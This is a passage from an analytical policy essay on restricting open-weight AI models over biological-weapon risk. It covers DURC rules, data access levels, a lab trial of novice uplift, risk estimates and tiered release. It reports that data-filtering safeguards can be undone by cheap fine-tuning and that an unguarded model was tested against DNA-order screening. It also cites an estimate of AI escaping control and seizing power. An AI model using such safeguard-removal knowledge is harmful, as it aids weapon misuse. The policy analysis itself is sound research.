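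Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede a problem with their own proposal to extend the DURC rules to AI. The rules require someone to weigh risks against benefits, but developers do not build language models for a specific purpose, so there is no definite benefit to weigh. One established survey lists 21 types of harm from language models, while the benefits are difficult to quantify. Grinbaum and Adomaitis add that experts in biology have never agreed on the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research either, and that interested parties can manipulate the calculation.

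Kapoor and colleagues describe what would be lost by restricting the release of model weights. A hospital that has the weights can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers can study the model's internals, including for safety research, and can repeat an experiment later, which is often impossible with closed models because companies retire them. Developers can adapt a model to neglected languages, and no single firm decides what it may say. Some of these benefits are limited, because much research also needs the training data, which most developers do not release, and open weights do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

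The pseudonymous reviewer noted that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and argued that even a hundred such attacks might be worth accepting if open models sped up cures for several cancers. The author from Gopal's team replied that anthrax was the wrong comparison, because the feared agent is one that spreads from person to person and could start a pandemic from a single release. The author also thought it inconsistent to count future cures but not future weapons, since both would draw on the same understanding of biology. The objection from generality therefore shows that withholding a general model means giving up substantial benefits. Whether that loss is justified depends on the size of the danger, which the two sides dispute.

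Many biosecurity specialists have responded by narrowing their focus. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), concentrate on models trained on biological data and want evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". They accept, citing Kapoor and colleagues, that evaluators should consider what a model adds to existing tools. They draw on the history of dual-use research for a list of abilities to test for before release, such as predicting how a virus could escape immunity.

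Pannu and colleagues would not test models against a list of named pathogens. Biologists now combine parts of different organisms, and a list, though it gives clear rules, can create false confidence while new dangers develop outside it. They want each test to have a threshold set in advance and a planned response, such as removing data, restricting access or sending the model to the government for a risk-benefit review. They admit that much of the method has yet to be developed. Question-and-answer tests designed for chatbots do not work on a model that produces genetic sequences, and checking whether a dangerous design functions would mean building it, so evaluators need harmless substitutes.

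*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes moving the restriction one stage earlier, from the model to the data. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which resemble laboratory safety levels only in name.

| Level | Data, in outline | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General sequence and structure data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
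| 2 | Data on properties such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on users' identity |
| 3 | Data on properties such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced properties, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

The case for this approach rests on experiments with two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left certain viral data out of their training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers who helped write the proposal trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, its predictions about those viruses improved. Esvelt objects that the user of an open-weight model can put the missing data back, but the user would first have to obtain it. Making such data takes money and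 laboratory expertise, while computing power is widely available.

The proposal would still restrict some weights. Scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside secure computing facilities, which should prevent them from taking out the weights of models trained on it. The rules would cover only new data, and they assume that a model can't learn dangerous skills without laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If that approach improves enough, they would have to revise the levels.

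More than 100 researchers endorsed broadly similar controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), asks governments to reassess the restrictions regularly and to preserve open access in almost all other fields. In *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern. This position is much narrower than the argument for withholding the weights of general-purpose models.

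Even narrow controls could do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia post sympathetic to the proposal, raises this possibility. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help only if officials acted quickly, and in the first weeks they may not know how significant the outbreak is.

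### Rules that bind only grantees

Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the main AI developers do not need the public money through which the US government enforces its DURC rules. They also point out that people develop language models in many countries, so one government's rules may not prevent misuse elsewhere, and that a developer could work in secret. For these reasons, they think any framework for governing generative AI will lack effective enforcement.

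Grinbaum and Adomaitis also concede that researchers without an established reputation would struggle most to comply with strict rules, and that the rules look only a few years ahead, while language models may change language and culture over a much longer period. Official guidance in biology asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think this task suits lawyers better than laboratory biologists. The recommendations entered official policy but, in their view, made no lasting impression on science.

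The funding objection rules out copying the DURC policies as they stand, but it does not show that AI companies are beyond regulation. Legislation can bind people who take no public money, as the select-agent rules already do. Bloomfield and colleagues see the reliance on grants as a mistake and want Congress to correct it by creating an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would apply to all scientists regardless of who funds their work. If Congress is slow, NIH could issue a first version for its own grantees, as it once did with rules on human research subjects.

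The liability scheme that Gopal and colleagues proposed would not need grants either, but Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) warn in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that licensing and liability for downstream harm would probably damage open developers disproportionately. A developer that has published its weights would have to answer for users it cannot watch or cut off. Critics of the insurance requirement said it amounted to a ban, and argued that a similar rule for software in 1995 would have prevented most open-source programs. Supporters replied that insurance would be cheap for a model that was demonstrably safe. Bommasani and colleagues would aim some controls at later choke points, such as the screening of DNA orders in biology.

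### Whether biology's rules are worth copying

Some longtime advocates of stricter rules for biology were uneasy about the July 2026 policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control of dangerous pathogen research, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could carry it out in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, telling Reardon she thought the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease.

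The tuberculosis projects halted in 2025 help explain their concern, since the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. According to Huxiu, officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Scientists complained that the wording on risks and benefits was too broad to tell beforehand whether an experiment would break the rules. A researcher who could lose federal funding over a misjudgement has good reason to avoid any experiment that might break them.

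The policy's defenders emphasise its strength. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, called it a "paradigm shift" and praised its enforcement, accountability and transparency, according to *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026). This responds to people who thought the earlier rules were too weak, but it does not tell a scientist which experiments are forbidden.

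Rules for this research can be made more specific, however. When the White House issued its previous policy in May 2024, Lipsitch gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024), of the New York Times, that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that other specialists judged existing restrictions insufficient and expected the new policy to set concrete rules. The policy never took effect. The school reported that Lipsitch also cautiously supported the executive order that replaced it, while several other experts found the order's wording vague and overly broad. AI policymakers looking to biology can therefore draw on either a well-regarded set of rules that has never been tried or a set in force that even sympathetic experts find unclear.

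Bloomfield and colleagues use this history mostly as a list of errors to avoid. They fault the DURC policies for asking scientists whether a more infectious pathogen is "reasonably anticipated", and criticise NIH for overseeing research it also funds. They want objective rules, a neutral body to enforce them, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. But objective rules would bring back some of the rigidity that led Pannu and colleagues to reject lists of pathogens, because the board would have to specify virus families, types of data and quantities to make the data levels precise.

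In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe advised AI researchers more generally not to rely on computer security alone, but to study a broad set of neighbouring fields and then write rules for AI's own problems. Their advice applies equally to anyone who would now take the rules from biology. *Deterrence by Resilience*, the Belfer Center's August 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, likewise makes separate recommendations for general-purpose AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis and laboratories. Four of the report's seven chapters deal with detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding to it and making society more resilient, all of which would be useful whether or not developers release their models' weights.

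## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

The two sides disagree about three matters of fact: whether models help people do dangerous biology they could not do otherwise, whether anyone can estimate the harm well enough to base a rule on it, and whether withholding weights stops a dangerous ability from spreading or only delays it.

### Whether models add real danger

Critics of the 2023 experiment by Gopal's team complained that it had no comparison group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial that had one and took place in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then sold by Anthropic,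 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent), and chance easily explains the difference.

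The secondary results, however, lean towards a benefit from the models. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. On the core task that most people completed, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The model group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but are consistent with a moderate one.

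The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people finished. Hong's team had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates the team observed, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

Many readers took the result as evidence for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) weakened that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by examining the participants' notebooks and chats. One task began with a choice that people could make at a computer alone. Only 29 people in the model group had used a combination that could have worked, but the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing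 correctly. Since only 12 succeeded, the higher count made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. With the corrected count, the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent, although the people who chose well may also have been more able. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

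Other specialists doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows what a determined person can learn, though it involved chemicals rather than viruses.

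AI developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would suggest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collected statements from three of them. Google warned that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon reach the company's threshold for helping novices cause harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* links Anthropic's decision to an internal trial in which access to the model improved people's performance 2.53-fold, though the participants drafted plans and did no laboratory work.

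In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a higher threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

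These judgements are consistent with Hong's result. A company that adds safeguards when it cannot rule out danger requires evidence that the model is safe, while opponents of restriction usually require evidence that it is dangerous. An inconclusive trial provides neither, so both sides can keep their positions.

Written tests don't show how much real risk a model poses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61 per cent on a difficult virology test, counting only the questions it answered, while human experts scored 21.6 per cent. But the models in Hong's trial came from a generation that already outperformed experts on such tests, and novices who used them still finished no more often than those who didn't. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about the difference between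 such scores and an estimate of real risk.

There is little evidence about open-weight models specifically. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking, not biology. A microbiology researcher's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), informally compares models on one harmless question. An expert colleague scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's model at 85 per cent and Claude Opus 5's answer at 75 per cent, while Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one judge are weak evidence, but the post does show how strict safeguards can push legitimate scientists towards open-weight models.

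Repeating Hong's trial with late-2026 models would do the most to change minds on either side, especially if one group used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and another consisted of trained biologists. Nobody seems to have tested trained biologists in a laboratory. Detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per cent would take roughly 300 people in each group. If the rate doubled or trebled, it would be hard to keep arguing that lack of information is not the obstacle. If a trial of that size found no difference, people who want to withhold weights because of what novices might do would lose their main empirical claim.

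### Whether anyone can estimate the harm

Biologists have already tried to settle a similar dispute by calculation. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory working on transmissible influenza would accidentally start a pandemic. US laboratories handling dangerous agents had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would lead to widespread infection at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They assumed that the virus would infect between a quarter and two-fifths of humanity and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected, which gave an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

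Ron Fouchier, who had run one of the two H5N1 experiments, replied in 2015 that an average over many laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own. His staff worked under stricter containment, had been vaccinated, and could get antiviral drugs and be isolated after an accident. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the annual chance is between 3 million and 30 million times lower than the one he was answering.

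Most of that difference comes from how the two sides treat safeguards. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities gives a tiny number, but that number is valid only if they fail independently. A single unnoticed error can defeat several at once, as when the CDC unknowingly sent out contaminated influenza samples in 2014. Fouchier was right that a good laboratory is safer than an average one, but nobody had the data to say how much safer. Better accident records would have narrowed the range of estimates.

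The government acted without waiting for agreement. During the funding pause, it commissioned a long assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which relied heavily on comparing altered strains with natural ones. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers were then to judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks, without having to give a number. Biology thus offers a precedent for regulating under deep uncertainty, but offers no way to remove it.

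The best-known public estimate for open-weight models comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a catastrophe. He used COVID-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people, as the typical event, and assumed that open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

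A chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 deaths. Reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33 per cent or an average pandemic worse than COVID-19, and Greenblatt does not break the figure down further. He calls it very uncertain and says it depends mostly on how many slightly competent people would attempt an attack, a number that could rise if one well-publicised case inspired imitators. A commenter objected that terrorists seldom choose the most destructive method. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but a few exceptions are enough to produce a probability this small.

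Lipsitch and Inglesby could start from a count of infections, but Greenblatt had no record of AI-assisted attacks, so he had to start from a judgement. His estimate applies only once models give amateurs significant help. He thought it plausible, at perhaps 35 per cent, that OpenAI's o3 had already passed that point. Participants in Hong's trial had access to o3, and their results make that look less likely but don't rule it out.

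Valuing each life at between $1 million and $10 million, Greenblatt put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were as large. Taken alone, that estimate favours restriction. He nevertheless argued that people who worry most about AI should not campaign against such releases. He saw a roughly 30 per cent chance that AI systems would eventually escape human control and seize power, and put expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. He argued that open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to prevent a takeover, and that they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

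Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people. On Greenblatt's numbers, a year of releases would therefore be justified if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect so small, or be sure of its direction, since open weights may also speed up the development of dangerous systems. A reader who thinks an AI takeover very unlikely can accept Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from pandemics and conclude that the weights should stay private.

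Greenblatt did not campaign for release either. He described it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thought a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He opposed campaigning against open models partly for tactical reasons, because they are popular and he preferred to spend political effort elsewhere. He would probably oppose release once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or contribute to the design of new weapons. His case for openness would also be weaker if outside safety researchers had better access to closed models. One commenter thought he already overstated that case, since safety researchers mostly used small open models and had hardly used the largest.

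Greenblatt also expected better screening of DNA orders to remove most of the danger from amateurs. SecureBio has since tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could get past commercial screening software. A version without safeguards scored about 70 per cent. An early version with only its outer filters switched off refused 2 per cent of the requests, and OpenAI corrected this before launch. If open-weight models reach the same level and screening does not improve too, it will protect less than Greenblatt assumed.

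### Whether a restriction can hold

A funding rule can prevent an experiment for years because few laboratories have the staff and containment for it. Even so, two teams made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets at almost the same time. AI developers follow one another at least as closely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag varies by skill. It was six to seven months for hacking in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and about seven months on a visual reasoning test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, but none of these figures is for biology.

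Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which ranked first among them in the hacking comparison. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. An American rule would not bind these companies, so if US developers alone withheld their weights, people elsewhere could probably download a comparable model within a year.

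The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public and found that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. TechInformed reported that it completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 11 for an earlier Chinese model and 28.5 for the leading American ones. Moonshot released the weights anyway. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the spread of such models as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers can achieve little.

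Beijing may not allow open-weight releases indefinitely. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter Chinese rules might be imminent as the country's models approached the frontier. If China held back weights, restrictions elsewhere would be far more effective. If it does not, withholding weights elsewhere gives governments some extra months, which are useful if they use them for testing and for defences such as DNA screening.

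Some developers hope to avoid the choice by releasing models that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering texts on hazardous biology out of the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, but their other abilities did not suffer. Fine-tuning usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but these models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. No defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together.

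Data filtering seems to work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. In the largest models, this set back the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

However, money and effort are better measures of what an attack takes than training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost someone with a suitable dataset less than $100 in computing. They also trained their own models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on protein sequences that excluded those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predictions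 about viral proteins, more so in larger models, and hardly affected other predictions. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, for at most about $80 even in the largest model.

UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights. The new results weaken that justification wherever the filtered-out data is easy to get. They also give some support to proposals to control the data itself, although many viral sequences are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows attackers down without blocking them, and that AI coding assistants now reduce the expertise needed to retrain a biological model.

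US policy has so far left the decision to developers. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reported on open-weight models under an order from President Biden. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for specific signs of danger and be ready to act. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models, partly so that the world would build on American ones. Competition has since strengthened that motive. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

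*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a middle course in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that this is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, through an application process like the one for sensitive medical data. Others could experiment with it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

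The vetted tier would give researchers much of what Greenblatt values in open weights. It would also depend on every recipient keeping the files secure, because one leak would turn a limited release into an open one. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that licence terms offer little protection, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Their plan also depends on countries adopting similar thresholds. When they wrote, in mid-2025, no common standard existed, and one company could offer a free download equivalent to a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.
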